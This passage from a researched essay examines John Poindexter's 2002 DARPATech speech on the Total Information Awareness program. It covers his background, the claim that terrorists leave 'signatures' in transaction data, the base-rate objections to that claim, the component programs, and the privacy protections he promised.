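# John Poindexter's DARPATech 2002 speech on the Information Awareness Office

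## Who was speaking, and how he framed the threat

On 2 August 2002 John Poindexter, a retired US Navy admiral, gave a short talk at a technology conference in Anaheim, California, about the Pentagon office he had directed since January. The office was developing software to find terrorists through the records their activities leave. In *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, Poindexter (2002) presented its main project, a prototype system called Total Information Awareness (TIA). By the end of the year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, the project had become a public controversy, mostly over privacy.

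The office belonged to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military and was created in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. Its director, Tony Tether, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency exists to bridge the gap between fundamental discoveries and their military use, and he counted stealth aircraft and Internet technologies among its results (Tether, 2002, *Statement by Dr. Tony Tether*). DARPA is small, and in his opening speech to the Anaheim conference Tether described about 140 program managers who each arrive with an idea, stay four years and pay outside contractors to try it (Tether, 2002, *DARPA State of the Union*).

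Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, several DARPA offices had programs relevant to terrorism. Poindexter's deputy, Robert Popp, explained in AFCEA's *Researchers Leave Terrorists Nowhere to Hide* that the agency afterwards combined these programs in one office, the Information Awareness Office (IAO). The Department of Defense (2003) dates the office's founding to January 2002. In Federal Computer Week's *DARPA developing info awareness* (2002), Popp put its budget for fiscal 2003 at about $150 million, up from about $96 million. A "significant amount" of that went to Total Information Awareness (TIA), which was meant to combine the office's separate tools into one working system for analysts. The Pentagon renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness in May 2003.

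### Poindexter before 2002

Poindexter held a doctorate in physics and had commanded ships before he joined the National Security Council staff in 1981. He became President Reagan's national security adviser in December 1985 and lost the post within a year over the Iran-Contra affair. Council staff had secretly arranged arms sales to Iran, and money from the sales had gone to the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels whom Congress had barred US intelligence agencies from supporting militarily. In April 1990 a jury convicted him of five felonies: one count of conspiracy, two of obstructing Congress and two of making false statements to it. The judge sentenced him to six months in prison. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter* describes him as a computer expert. He had deleted 5,012 messages from a computer system in the week the affair broke, but investigators recovered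 copies from backup tapes, and these became part of the evidence.

An appeals court reversed all five of Poindexter's convictions in November 1991. Congress had compelled him to testify in 1987 under a grant of immunity, which forbids prosecutors to use such testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. Oliver North, his former subordinate, later testified at Poindexter's trial. North had watched the immunized testimony on television, studied it for days, and said he could not separate it from his own memory. Ginsburg (1991), writing for the court in *United States of America v. John M. Poindexter*, held that the prosecutor had to show that the immunized testimony had not influenced the evidence, and had failed to do so. The court had an additional reason to reverse the two obstruction counts, because the statute could not constitutionally cover lying to Congress. It did not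 find that Poindexter had told the truth, and it rejected his argument that the false-statements law did not cover statements to Congress. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1992.

He later worked as a technology consultant. Markoff (2002) reported in the New York Times article *Chief Takes Over at Agency To Thwart Attacks on U.S* that from 1995 he was a contractor on Genoa, a DARPA project to give national security managers better access to information in a crisis. (Markoff misdates the conviction to 1986.) According to the same article, privacy advocates also distrusted Poindexter because in the 1980s he had tried to put the military in charge of computer security for the whole federal government and for private industry.

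Tether described the appointment in a 2007 interview, DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*. After the attacks, a former DARPA employee phoned him about a program the agency had once tried to start. The caller declined to come back and run it, and suggested Poindexter, who briefed Tether on a Saturday. Tether remembered him arguing that with such a program in place the attacks could not have come without warning, a claim nobody could test. Tether agreed, but he saw a sensitivity in the plan that he said had less to do with the program than with "John Poindexter", so he took him to see Pete Aldridge, the under secretary of defense responsible for technology.

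### The occasion and the text

DARPATech was the agency's own symposium. According to a registration notice that Burke (2002), a DARPA program manager, forwarded in July, it was scheduled for 30 July to 2 August at the Anaheim Marriott, with a fee of $650. The notice was aimed at executives, research managers, engineers, corporate investment planners, and officers looking for technology the armed services could adopt. Attendees came to find out what DARPA would fund. Tether advised them to seek out the newest program managers, whose ideas had not yet become contracts.

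Poindexter also used the speech to recruit. Near the end, he reminded the audience that his office had an open call for proposals and asked for ideas it had not yet seen. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group that sued to obtain the office's correspondence, describes the call in EPIC (2003). DARPA published it on 21 March 2002 and kept it open for a year. It covered very large databases, software to help teams reason together, and the prototype itself, and it excluded research that would merely improve on existing practice. Most winners could expect between $200,000 and $1 million a year. Federal Computer Week reported more than 170 proposals by October, and 26 of the 180 reply letters that EPIC received were approvals. So when Poindexter called his system "visionary" and its problems very hard, he was making the work attractive to the engineers in his audience.

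The office was already public knowledge when Poindexter spoke on 2 August. Markoff had reported its creation and Poindexter's appointment on 13 February, and the White House press secretary defended the choice before the end of that month. Tether introduced the office to the Senate on 10 April. That same month DARPA (2002) described both the office and TIA in its *Fact File*, a compendium of its programs, with the sentence about terrorists in "shadowy networks" that Poindexter would use almost word for word in August. Tether also gave the conference a preview three days before Poindexter's talk. Poindexter himself had refused Markoff an interview, and a National Journal article of September, Government Executive's *Terrorist-tracking tools*, calls the talk his first public appearance in the post. The speech can be called the first major public account only in the sense that the director himself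 had not explained in public before how the parts were meant to fit together.

The surviving document is a script labeled "Remarks as prepared for delivery", so Poindexter may have departed from it on the day. The quotations in Government Executive match it closely, but the reporter may have worked from the same script. Poindexter also showed a video and slides, which the script mentions ("This is a list of transaction categories") but does not reproduce. The list of presentations on DARPA's website (DARPA, 2002) has slides for every other DARPA speaker but nothing for Poindexter.

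The talk is about twenty paragraphs long. Poindexter opened with how the threat had changed since the Cold War, said information technology was most of the answer, and promised both security and privacy. He then introduced TIA and the "transaction space", his name for the records left by payments, travel and other everyday dealings. He described two groups of users, analysts who would build competing explanations of the evidence and policy staff who would weigh possible responses, and went through the office's programs, naming each manager. Next he said the office would generate artificial records for testing, and he discussed the policy issues that real data would raise. He then called for proposals and closed with a remark on what else would have to change. The program managers spoke after him.

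### Unknown people in an ocean of noise

Poindexter said that during his White House years it was "relatively simple to identify our intelligence collection targets", even if the information itself might be hard to get. A collection target is whatever an agency sets out to gather information about, such as a missile base or a foreign ministry. He said the most serious danger was now an asymmetric threat, which comes from an opponent who is far weaker than a state and avoids the state's strengths. The targets had become thousands of people "whose identities and whereabouts we do not always know".

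This reverses the usual order of intelligence work, in which an agency identifies its target and then chooses what to collect. An agency that does not know its target has to collect first and hope that the target emerges. In a later interview, reported in O'Harrow's *John Poindexter*, Poindexter said that against terrorists one lacks the "luxury" of pinpointing what intelligence to collect. Collecting first means handling information about a great many people who are of no interest, and most of the later quarrel over TIA grew out of this.

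The contrast with the Cold War is probably too simple, because the Reagan White House also had trouble with enemies who were not states. One purpose of the arms sales to Iran, as Ginsburg recounts, was to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Still, the broad claim that US intelligence had developed around large, visible opponents was DARPA's general view, which it had published in April.

Poindexter compared the new problem to "finding submarines in an ocean of noise". He had directed anti-submarine operations as commander of a destroyer squadron. A sonar operator tries to pick out the faint, regular sound of a submarine's machinery from the noise of waves, animals and merchant ships. This takes many sensors, long recordings, and knowledge of what submarines sound like. Popp took the comparison literally and told AFCEA that finding terrorists was a signal processing problem with three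 difficulties: the signal is extremely weak against the noise, the number of potential targets is enormous, and the events lie years apart, as the World Trade Center attacks of 1993 and 2001 did.

The third difficulty weakens the analogy more than Popp acknowledged. Navies can learn what a submarine sounds like by recording it repeatedly, but large terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another, so they provide few examples to learn from. A submarine also cannot run without noisy machinery, while people who suspect they are being monitored can change what they do. And the noise that analysts would have to filter out is data about other people's lives. Poindexter called the problems only "somewhat analogous". The comparison does explain why he wanted so much data, since a weak signal may show up across many sources when no single source reveals it. But it works only if terrorists leave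 a pattern that a computer can recognize, and he went on to assert that they do so in the transaction space.

### Stovepipes and dots

Poindexter said he thought the solution was "largely associated with information technology". He wanted better ways to find new sources of data, mine old and new ones, turn the results into knowledge and give decision-makers options they could act on. He also wanted to break down the "stovepipes", the closed stores of information that each agency keeps to itself, or "at least punch holes in them". He proposed that teams work "on the edges of existing organizations", with software that let them share what they had, but he did not propose merging the agencies.

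There were two explanations of September 11, and they called for different remedies. The first was that the government already had the facts but failed to put them together. Tether told DARPA's interviewer that he had thought on the day itself that it would turn out "we had all the data". If so, sharing existing information is most of the remedy, and the government needs no new information about anybody. The second explanation was that the facts were missing. The *Fact File* calls US information about foreign terrorists "spotty at best" and doubts that integrating and extending existing intelligence systems would give enough coverage. Poindexter wanted both more sharing and new data, but leaned towards new data. He said that people talk about connecting the dots when one of the problems is "to know which dots to connect". The argument for new sources of data rests on that remark, and he offered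 no evidence from the attacks to support it.

### From detection to prevention

According to the script, the system was supposed to "detect, classify, identify, and track terrorists" so as to understand their plans and act to stop them. Poindexter did not define these steps, but the terms come from military sensing, and a submarine hunt illustrates them. Detecting means noticing that something is there, classifying means deciding what kind of thing it is (a submarine rather than a whale), identifying means establishing which submarine it is, and tracking means following it over time. Applied to a person, the process goes from an odd pattern in the data, to a judgment that the pattern looks like terrorism, to a name, to continuing surveillance of whoever has that name. Two further steps, which sonar cannot perform, are working out what the person intends and intervening before they act, which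 DARPA's other documents call preemption.

The chain was standard at the office, and its wording varied little. The call for proposals has nearly the same list, and Popp repeated it in October without "identify". A more important difference is that Poindexter's sentence has only "terrorists", where the call, the *Fact File* and the office's web page have "foreign terrorists". He did say "foreign terrorist activities" later in the talk, so the omission may mean nothing, but a listener worried about domestic surveillance would not have heard that limit when he stated the system's purpose.

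DARPA's web page *Total Information Awareness (TIA) System* (2002) also lists three targets that Poindexter left out of the speech: the system should increase information coverage tenfold, issue focused warnings within an hour of a triggering event, and hold patterns that cover 90 percent of previously known foreign terrorist attacks. None of these targets, which all measure how much the system catches, limits how many innocent people it may flag.

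Poindexter conceded at the end of the speech that software would not be enough, because countering terrorism requires "co-evolution" in four areas: technology, process and operations, policy, and culture. A tool for sharing files, for example, is of little use to agencies whose rules forbid sharing or whose staff are rewarded for keeping secrets. He said his office was responsible only for technology and for making sure that the people who decide on the other three areas know "what is possible and what isn't".

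Some critics rejected this division of labor, Government Executive reported, arguing that a prototype's architecture already determines what information the government will collect, what it will treat as important and how it will use it. Poindexter answered in the later interview with O'Harrow that Congress and the executive branch would decide whether any such system went into operation. That meets only part of the objection, because engineers would already have made many of the choices that worried the critics by the time Congress voted on a finished system.

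## The claim that terrorists leave signatures in the transaction space

The case for TIA rested on one sentence of the speech. If terrorist organizations are going to attack the United States, Poindexter said, "their people must engage in transactions and they will leave signatures" in the transaction space. A signature is a pattern in data that gives away an activity, as a sound gives away a submarine. The sentence runs several steps together:

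1. An attack needs people to plan it and carry it out.
2. Those people must make transactions. They travel, rent rooms, buy materials and call one another.
3. Transactions leave records with companies and governments.
4. The records of a plot form a pattern.
5. A computer can tell that pattern from the ones everybody else leaves.

Poindexter stated as fact that this form of warfare "has an information signature". He said only that "we must be able to pick this signal out of the noise" about detecting it, which leaves open whether anyone can.

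Poindexter's slide of transaction categories was "meant to be inclusive". A chart on DARPA's website probably matched the slide. EPIC (2002) listed the chart's categories as financial, education, travel, medical, veterinary, country entry, transportation, housing, government, critical resources and communications. The list may include veterinary records because the office also had a program to detect releases of biological agents, some of which infect animals.

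Plotters almost certainly leave records. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, collected the traces of the September 11 hijackers, who had bank accounts, driver's licenses, e-mail accounts and post office boxes, many in their own names. The San Diego telephone directory listed one of them. Several shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card when they booked their flights. A more careful group could use cash and false names, and a lone attacker has no accomplices to contact, but hardly anyone can prepare a large attack without leaving some trace.

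The idea that these traces are distinctive enough to find before an attack is a hypothesis. Aldridge, the under secretary of defense, gave three examples in Route Fifty's *DARPA's plans for data mining draw criticism* (2002): entering the country, getting a driver's license, and learning to fly. Many harmless people do all three. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) lists more specific signs, such as flight students interested in level flight but not in takeoff and landing, and last-minute cash purchases of one-way tickets, but investigators recognized these in retrospect. The hijackers also did not all behave alike, since some of the tickets that Jonas and Harper describe were bought with a Visa card.

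Poindexter's office was more cautious elsewhere. His deputy Popp said in Nextgov's *All eyes on Total Info Awareness* (2002) that TIA's purpose was to determine whether such searches were feasible. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) uses the word "hypothesis" for the idea that transaction data from outside the government would help.

### Twenty-five transactions to reach Anaheim

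Another speaker at the conference, Ted Senator, illustrated how the idea was supposed to work. In *Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery Program*, a talk named after the program he managed, he asked audience members how many transactions they had each made to attend. In his script, most people picked a low number. Senator counted more than 25 of his own, including airline tickets, a hotel, airport transport, registration, and e-mails to colleagues and friends.

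He then said that from such records he could tell who was traveling alone, who had brought a family, and who planned ahead. He said he could also pick out government staff and contractors and, with enough data, perhaps separate DARPATech attendees from Disneyland visitors. He would not need names if he could tie all of one person's transactions together and keep the links between people. The more complex the plan, he said, the earlier its transactions begin, and the pattern gets clearer as the date approaches.

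Senator then reversed the problem and asked how he could have inferred from travel records that DARPATech existed if he had never heard of it. A large group was gathering at a hotel, but that hotel held conventions all the time. He told the audience to think about it and moved on without giving an answer. His example works well for somebody who already knows there is a conference and wants to sort the people coming to it, but an analyst looking for an unknown plot is in the position of somebody who has never heard of the conference.

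Senator explained that terrorists are hard to detect because skilled ones try to look ordinary. Fraud detection looks for outliers, meaning behavior that is statistically unusual for the person or the peer group, such as a cashier with far higher losses than other cashiers. He proposed looking instead for "in-liers", which are actions that are normal one by one and suspicious only in combination. For example, getting a pilot's license, overstaying a visa, or paying cash for a last-minute ticket is not by itself evidence of terrorism.

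Finding a needle in a haystack would be easier, he said, because needles differ from hay. His task was to find dangerous groups of needles in stacks of needle pieces, when nobody can tell whether a needle is dangerous until it is partly assembled. "In principle at least", that means tracking every piece all the time and considering every combination. A million records make about 500 billion pairs and more than 160 quadrillion triples. Hiring more analysts does not help, because dividing the pieces among more people makes it less likely that the same person will see two pieces that belong together.

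### Where a search could start

Nobody can examine every combination, so a search has to start somewhere, and Senator compared three possibilities.

An agency could match large transaction databases against one another to find people who are repeatedly in the same place at the same time. Senator said that the technology existed, but that it finds groups without showing whether they are doing anything suspicious. It also depends on guesses about how likely coincidences are, such as two strangers being at the same airport together. He acknowledged "important and legitimate" legal and policy limits on its use.

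An agency could instead monitor data for known signs of illegal activity, which would find the kinds of threat that people have already seen or suspected. Card companies can learn to detect a new kind of fraud from its first few victims, but a government cannot learn that way when attacks are on the scale of September 11.

Senator's program instead began with the reports that police and intelligence agencies already held, a finite body of text that was small compared with all the world's transactions. Analysts would start with the people named in those reports, then gather more information, including transactions, about them and their associates.

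Senator's plan, in which an intelligence report supplies the first dot, is narrower than what Poindexter said. Poindexter called the transaction space a source to be "mined to discover and track terrorists", and he wanted it to help show which dots to connect. The National Research Council read the program in this broader way, as analyzing transactions en masse and then picking out individuals by the transactions they took part in. The office never quite chose between the two approaches. A search that starts from reports cannot find a cell that no report mentions, and DARPA told Congress that it wanted to look for such "sleeper" cells by searching for patterns of planning and preparation.

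By May 2003 the agency's official account was that those patterns would come from a "red team", a group of experts who play the enemy. They would imagine attacks, work out what purchases and journeys each required, and give analysts a pattern to look for. Tether testified that month that DARPA was not pursuing data mining in the sense of combing data for previously unknown patterns. The report to Congress also says that the search is not for unusual patterns. These denials were too sweeping, because the same report describes research meant to suggest "previously unknown but potentially significant patterns", and Ted Senator had promised much the same the previous August.

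Searching for imagined plots avoids the need for past cases, but it can find only what the red team thought of. It also still involves searching innocent people's records. In testimony to a Pentagon advisory committee, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union gave the example of a scenario that involves buying several garden hoses, which would require the computer to check everyone in the database for garden hoses (Stanley (2003)). He also expected that analysts who kept adjusting and rerunning their scenarios would end up doing something close to data mining.

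### A test on ten million imaginary people

Poindexter proposed testing the claim without anyone's real records. A simulation would generate billions of artificial transactions as background noise, a red team would insert the transactions of a simulated terrorist organization, and the researchers would see whether they could "detect and understand this activity".

The report to Congress describes a simulated world in which software generated the calls, travel and purchases of about 10 million people. The designers also added innocent patterns that looked suspicious, because plotters would be easy to detect if no one else behaved suspiciously. The red team wrote its attacks by hand and was supposed to be "rational, innovative, and devious". University and commercial contractors then tried to find the plot in the simulated data.

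DARPA also said in advance that if its software could not extract terrorist signatures "even for simulated data, there is no reason to proceed". If the software succeeded, the government could begin to weigh its benefits against the loss of privacy.

DARPA was just beginning these tests when it reported in May 2003, and it had no results yet. It said that only research could show whether anyone can find such sparse evidence among so many transactions accurately enough to be useful. It did report other kinds of success. It said Senator's program had learned to tell relevant patterns of activity from similar legitimate ones, but it gave no error rates. Contractors had studied the network of September 11 hijackers and found that several measures of its structure changed shortly before the attacks, but they already knew who belonged to the network and when the attacks had happened. The Defense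 Department said that experiments in filtering real foreign intelligence had gone very well, but it classified the details.

Congress cut off the program's funds later in 2003, when the full prototype was still years away, and much of the research reportedly moved to a group working mainly for the National Security Agency. Harper (2007), answering written questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that secrecy made it hard to determine which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked. The National Research Council's committee nevertheless reached a general conclusion in 2008, writing that policy choices would be much simpler if computers could automatically find the digital tracks of terrorists, "but it is not possible to do so" (quoted in Reason, 2009). Reason adds that the committee objected to scanning the general population, but not to data mining directed at particular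 suspects.

A good result on synthetic data would have proved little about real data, because innocent people do unusual things that a simulation's programmers would not have thought to include, and these set off false alarms. Real records are also full of mistakes. The Congressional Research Service warned that linking databases could compound their errors, and concluded that a full test might need real data "with all its flaws".

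The test also risks being circular. DARPA planned to have red teams devise the patterns that analysts would search for, and it used a red team to write the plots for the test. If both groups share the same picture of how terrorists behave, a high score shows mainly that they agree with each other. Using real data would remove that problem, but testers could no longer count the plots the system missed. They know every plot in a simulation, whereas in real life, as DARPA conceded, nobody knows for certain that there was a plot to find until after the fact.

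### Why rare events swamp an accurate test

The objection that computer scientists pressed hardest follows from the rarity of terrorists, whatever the quality of the data. An example with invented numbers shows how.

If a population of 300 million contained 1,000 plotters, a test that flagged 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 990 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people. Such a test would be far better than anyone had reason to expect, yet only about one in 300 of the people it flagged would be a plotter.

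If everyone flagged by the first test then takes a second test of equal quality, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, about 980 of the plotters and only 300 innocent people remain flagged, so most of the remaining flags are right. But if whatever made innocent people look suspicious the first time often does so again, and the second test wrongly flags a tenth of them, 30,000 innocent people remain flagged.

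| Procedure | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 990 | about 300,000 | 0.3% |
| Two tests with independent errors | about 980 | about 300 | 77% |
| Two tests, the second repeating a tenth of the first's false flags | about 980 | about 30,000 | 3% |

The public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, raised the objection with the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2003. USACM's *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003) assumes that the system processes everyone's records monthly with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, which its signatories thought unachievably low. Under those assumptions, as many as 3 million citizens a year could come under false suspicion.

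According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA answered that such fears were exaggerated because the system would tag people only after multiple checks. The Service gave an example in which DARPA had already narrowed its search to a million records, 5,000 of them belonging to terrorists. With a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent each, investigators would still have to check about 200 suspects for every terrorist they caught. The Service compared this with a test of credit card fraud detection, in which a fifth of the transactions were fraudulent and investigators would have needed only 2.6 checks for every fraud they caught.

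Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Harper, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, also argued that terrorism provides too few examples to build a test of even modest quality. Marketers build their models from millions of customers, and card companies from many thousands of frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently, so Jonas and Harper saw no pattern to learn. Even with all their data, marketers are wrong about more than 90 percent of the people they target, though each wrong guess wastes only a piece of junk mail.

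Jonas and Harper's real-life example is Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, who searched his files in the days after September 11 for people who might have ties to terrorists. His criteria included religion and ethnicity. His final list had 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure rate above 99 percent. The list was still far better than chance, though Asher compiled it when he already knew what kind of people had carried out the attack.

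Jonas and Harper recommended starting with known suspects instead and following their connections. The CIA had linked two of the hijackers to al-Qaeda well before the attacks, and an ordinary public-records search might have located them. Senator had chosen a similar starting point inside Poindexter's office, so the disagreement was over searches that start with no suspect.

*Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003) is the most careful reply to the false-positive argument. Its three writers were computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, whose research Senator's program partly funded. They said they were not defending any particular system, but objected that the critics had imagined a crude one, which judges each person separately, answers only yes or no, and does so once. A better system, they argued, would give each person a score and then revise it using the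 scores of the people that person deals with.

They simulated 1,000 groups of five people, each group with a 2 percent chance of being a terrorist cell. Each person had four links to others, about half of them inside the group. The first pass gave everyone a noisy score, which averaged one and a half standard deviations higher for terrorists. The second pass replaced each person's score with the average of that score and their contacts' scores. An innocent person with an unusually high score usually has innocent contacts with ordinary scores, which pull the average down, while a terrorist's fellow cell members pull it up. The second pass was more accurate at every threshold. In another version, the system looked up links only around the highest-scoring 2 percent of people. This version lost some accuracy but needed complete records on only about a tenth of the population.

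This shows that a second look can help a good deal, but not that it helps enough. In the simulation, one person in 50 is a terrorist, compared with one in 300,000 in the illustration above. On a rough calculation from the main settings, a threshold that catches half the terrorists wrongly flags about 7 percent of innocent people on the first pass and around 3 percent on the second, which would be 9 million people in a population of 300 million. Jensen and colleagues called their model illustrative and did not offer it as proof that a real system could work.

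They also noted that the improvement depends on the first pass making its errors independently of who is linked to whom, an assumption they thought "almost certainly false for many specific cases". For example, a group of foreign students at the same flight school might share a nationality, a landlord and an interest in aircraft. Whatever raises one student's score would also raise the others', and averaging the scores would make the innocent group look like a cell. The method also doesn't help find a lone attacker, who has no fellow plotters to be linked to. Plotters who know about the system can stop calling one another, use false identities, or make extra contacts to hide the real ones.

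Independence also matters to the critics' numbers. Jensen and colleagues pointed out that USACM's figure of 3 million a year depends on each month's run flagging mostly new people. If the same innocent people come up every month, the annual total could be as little as a tenth of that, but a second check fails to remove such persistent errors.

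## The programs he announced and the privacy protection he promised

Poindexter named ten programs in the speech. Nine developed tools, and the tenth, TIA, was to combine them into one system. Cameras, translated documents, transcribed speech and health statistics would supply information. Other software would search the databases together, look for links between people, model what terrorist groups might do, and help officials choose a response. TIA would provide a common architecture with open standards, so engineers could add each component when it was ready.

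The table gives the starting years that DARPA reported to Congress in May 2003. The budget requests and the date for Genoa come from *Funding for Total Information Awareness programs* (Belasco, 2003), a memo by a defense budget specialist.

| Program | Task | First fiscal year | Request for fiscal 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genoa and Genoa II | Help teams reason about a crisis | 1997 or earlier; 2003 | $7.0 million |
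| Human Identification at a Distance (HumanID) | Recognize people from afar | 2000 | $14.5 million |
| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | Predict the attacks of particular groups | 2000 | $18.5 million |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) | Find connections in intelligence reports | 2001 | $14.0 million |
| Bio-Surveillance | Notice a biological attack early | 2001 | $13.5 million |
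| TIDES and EARS | Process foreign text and speech | 2002 | $22.1 million, with two successor programs |
| Genisys | Make many databases usable as one | 2003 | $11.0 million |
| TIA | Integrate the rest | 2003 | $10.0 million |

Genisys, Genoa II and TIA itself would not formally start until fiscal 2003 began on 1 October 2002, two months after Poindexter described them. He called Genisys and Genoa II new, and said that experiments with Army partners had already begun. By May 2003 DARPA had agreements with nine military and intelligence organizations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and had installed early tools on a classified network. Analysts used the tools to look for relationships in data from detainees from Afghanistan and to assess intelligence about Iraqi weapons. DARPA did not expect a full prototype before fiscal 2007.

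### The supporting programs

HumanID aimed to recognize people up to 500 feet away by face, gait or iris, in any weather and without their cooperation. Poindexter said it could be used in security systems or to "track potential terrorists". In two years its researchers halved the error rate of face recognition on frontal images taken indoors, which is a much easier task. They were also working on an iris sensor with a range of ten meters, but it needed the subject's cooperation.

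TIDES was to find, summarize and translate information in foreign languages, and EARS was to turn broadcasts and telephone calls into text. Most of the research was on English, Chinese and Arabic. The goal for EARS was to get no more than 5 to 10 percent of words wrong, which meant cutting the error rate to a third of what it was for broadcasts and a fifth for conversations.

Bio-Surveillance looked for sudden rises in school absences, calls to nurse hotlines and sales of over-the-counter medicines, which might reveal a biological attack before patients saw a doctor. It used totals and anonymous data, and it tested its methods on ordinary flu outbreaks. Poindexter had listed Bio-Surveillance and HumanID among the programs that TIA would integrate. Nine months later, DARPA told Congress that it had no definite plans to integrate Bio-Surveillance and that HumanID had no specific technology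 to hand over.

Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment built a separate model of each terrorist group it studied. Its researchers assumed that political, cultural and ideological events trigger a group's decision to attack, and they looked for those triggers. DARPA told Congress that it chose this approach because groups disguise and vary their behavior, which "dilutes most predictive patterns at detailed levels of planning and logistics". Poindexter hoped to find those patterns in the transaction space. DARPA called the two approaches complementary, but if its reasoning about disguise is right, searching transactions for signatures is less likely to work.

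DARPA's report also lists programs that are not in the speech. One is FutureMAP, a planned market in which participants would trade contracts that paid out if a given event, such as a terrorist attack, occurred.

### Genisys: many databases as one

Lieutenant Colonel Doug Dyer managed Genisys. In his own talk at the conference, *Genisys*, he traced the problem to 1970s database technology. Designers have to fix a database's structure before anyone can put data in it, and they choose their own names for the columns. One agency might call a column "surname", another might call it "family name", and a third might use a code. A program that searches all three databases has to be written to handle the way each one works.

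Dyer described three existing remedies and said each had drawbacks. Programmers can write an interface between every application and every database, but the number of interfaces grows with the square of the system's size. Ten applications and ten databases need up to 100 interfaces, and twenty of each need up to 400. Programmers can also use a query mediator, software that translates one question into the form each database understands, though Dyer said this often just moves the complexity into the mediator. Or they can rebuild the databases by hand, which costs the most.

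He proposed to start instead from an ontology, an agreed set of terms and relationships for some part of the world, such as travel or weapons. A crawler, like the software that indexes web pages, would discover the structure of each old database. Other tools would help people match that structure to the ontology, so that "surname", "family name" and the code all referred to the same concept. An analyst could then ask one question in a simple language without knowing where the answers were stored.

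Dyer also wanted Genisys to bring in new data, using "repositories" that could take in information of any format, record how certain it was, and fill themselves automatically from new feeds. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had tried to buy chemical munitions, stockpiled chemicals, and tested sarin on sheep in Australia. Dyer argued that different organizations held pieces of a predictive pattern, which they could have found by sharing and analyzing their information. But he mentioned that neighbors had reported noxious leaks near the cult's plant, that its leader had announced his intentions by radio, and that members had used sarin in another city months earlier. The police had made no arrests after the leaks. The case supports better sharing, but because the warning signs were so open, it is weak evidence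 that a government needs to search ordinary people's purchases.

By May 2003 the design had changed, and DARPA's contractor, AlphaTech, was using mediation, the approach Dyer had criticized. The databases would stay where they were, and software agents would query them as a federation. DARPA stressed that it was not building a "megadatabase", and conceded that its early presentations "may have been misinterpreted". Poindexter's speech can be read either way. He spoke of treating scattered databases "as if they were one centralized data base", which describes a federation, but he also wanted to put the relevant information from transactions in "large-scale repositories".

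### EELD: from reports to a graph

Ted Senator's program, EELD, began with the text of intelligence and police reports. Senator said software could already pick out names, places and dates with 90 to 95 percent accuracy, and he hoped to do as well with relationships. The software would have to extract from a sentence such as "the two men trained together in March" who was involved, in what role, and when. Three teams tried different methods. BBN, a technology company, trained a statistical model of language, while Syracuse University had software learn extraction rules for each new subject. SRA International extended a commercial product with types of links that interest intelligence agencies.

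The extracted facts would go into a graph, in which each node is a person, organization, place or thing and each line between nodes a relationship. Link discovery would then extend the graph. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated how likely it was that two people were meaningfully connected, or that two aliases belonged to one person. The company Cycorp added common-sense knowledge so that software could use travel times to judge whether an alias used in two cities could belong to one person. Other contractors wrote programs to find parts of the graph that partly matched a known suspicious pattern.

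The last component, pattern learning, was meant to improve those patterns. Software would learn from examples of suspicious and legitimate activity which arrangements of links distinguished the two. Most data-mining methods of the time worked on a table with one row per person, and several university groups were adapting them to data in which the information is in the links.

Senator's accuracy target was demanding, but it would still have left many errors in a long chain of links. If each extracted relationship is right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of three is fully correct about 73 percent of the time and a chain of five about 59 percent. Analysts could check a chain against the original reports, but this is harder with millions of commercial records. In May 2003, EELD was the only one of the office's data search programs with tools in the TIA network tests,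 and DARPA said those tools worked only on foreign intelligence.

### Genoa II: hypotheses and plausible futures

Poindexter said there would always be uncertainty about what terrorists were planning, so the tools had to "build models of competing hypotheses". Genoa, the project he had worked on as a contractor, already had software that let intelligence analysts set out an argument and its evidence. Genoa II was to extend this to senior policymakers.

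In his talk *Genoa II*, program manager Armour described how analysts and policymakers would work together. Analysts from different agencies would build structured arguments, models and simulations of a threat. A structured argument links each conclusion to the evidence for and against it, so that a colleague can see where the reasoning is weak. The two groups would then use this work to write scenarios covering the range of plausible futures, and the policymakers would compare possible responses. The software was also supposed to support formal risk analysis and keep a record of the reasoning for later use.

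Armour thought analysts spent too much time gathering and presenting information and too little analyzing it. He wanted software that let them "read everything without reading everything", by finding and preparing the relevant parts. He also acknowledged that the first Genoa had, in his view, improved understanding but slowed the work, because teams are slower than individuals. Genoa II was supposed to improve both understanding and speed within five years. Armour offered no measure of whether analysis had improved, and scenarios are hard to score when most of them never happen. Still, this part of TIA could have been useful even if no terrorist signature existed, since it worked on whatever evidence the agencies had.

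### What the privacy promise consisted of

Poindexter said his office was creating technology that would permit "both security and privacy", and that it had to protect "the private information on innocent citizens". He said that to protect people's rights, the systems must track terrorists and others who "mean us harm". This makes accuracy a privacy safeguard, but the system would still search innocent people's records. Poindexter named privacy technology as a goal of Genisys but described no mechanism for protecting those people. Dyer's talk gives three methods.

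The first was partitioning, which stores people's identities apart from their transactions. The system would rejoin the two only when investigators had evidence and legal authority. Partitioning could also limit users to the information their jobs required, so that disease control officials, for example, could see recent medical statistics that others could not. But a set of transactions can identify someone even without a name. Senator's pattern analysis needed each person's transactions to stay linked, and few people share the same home, workplace and flights.

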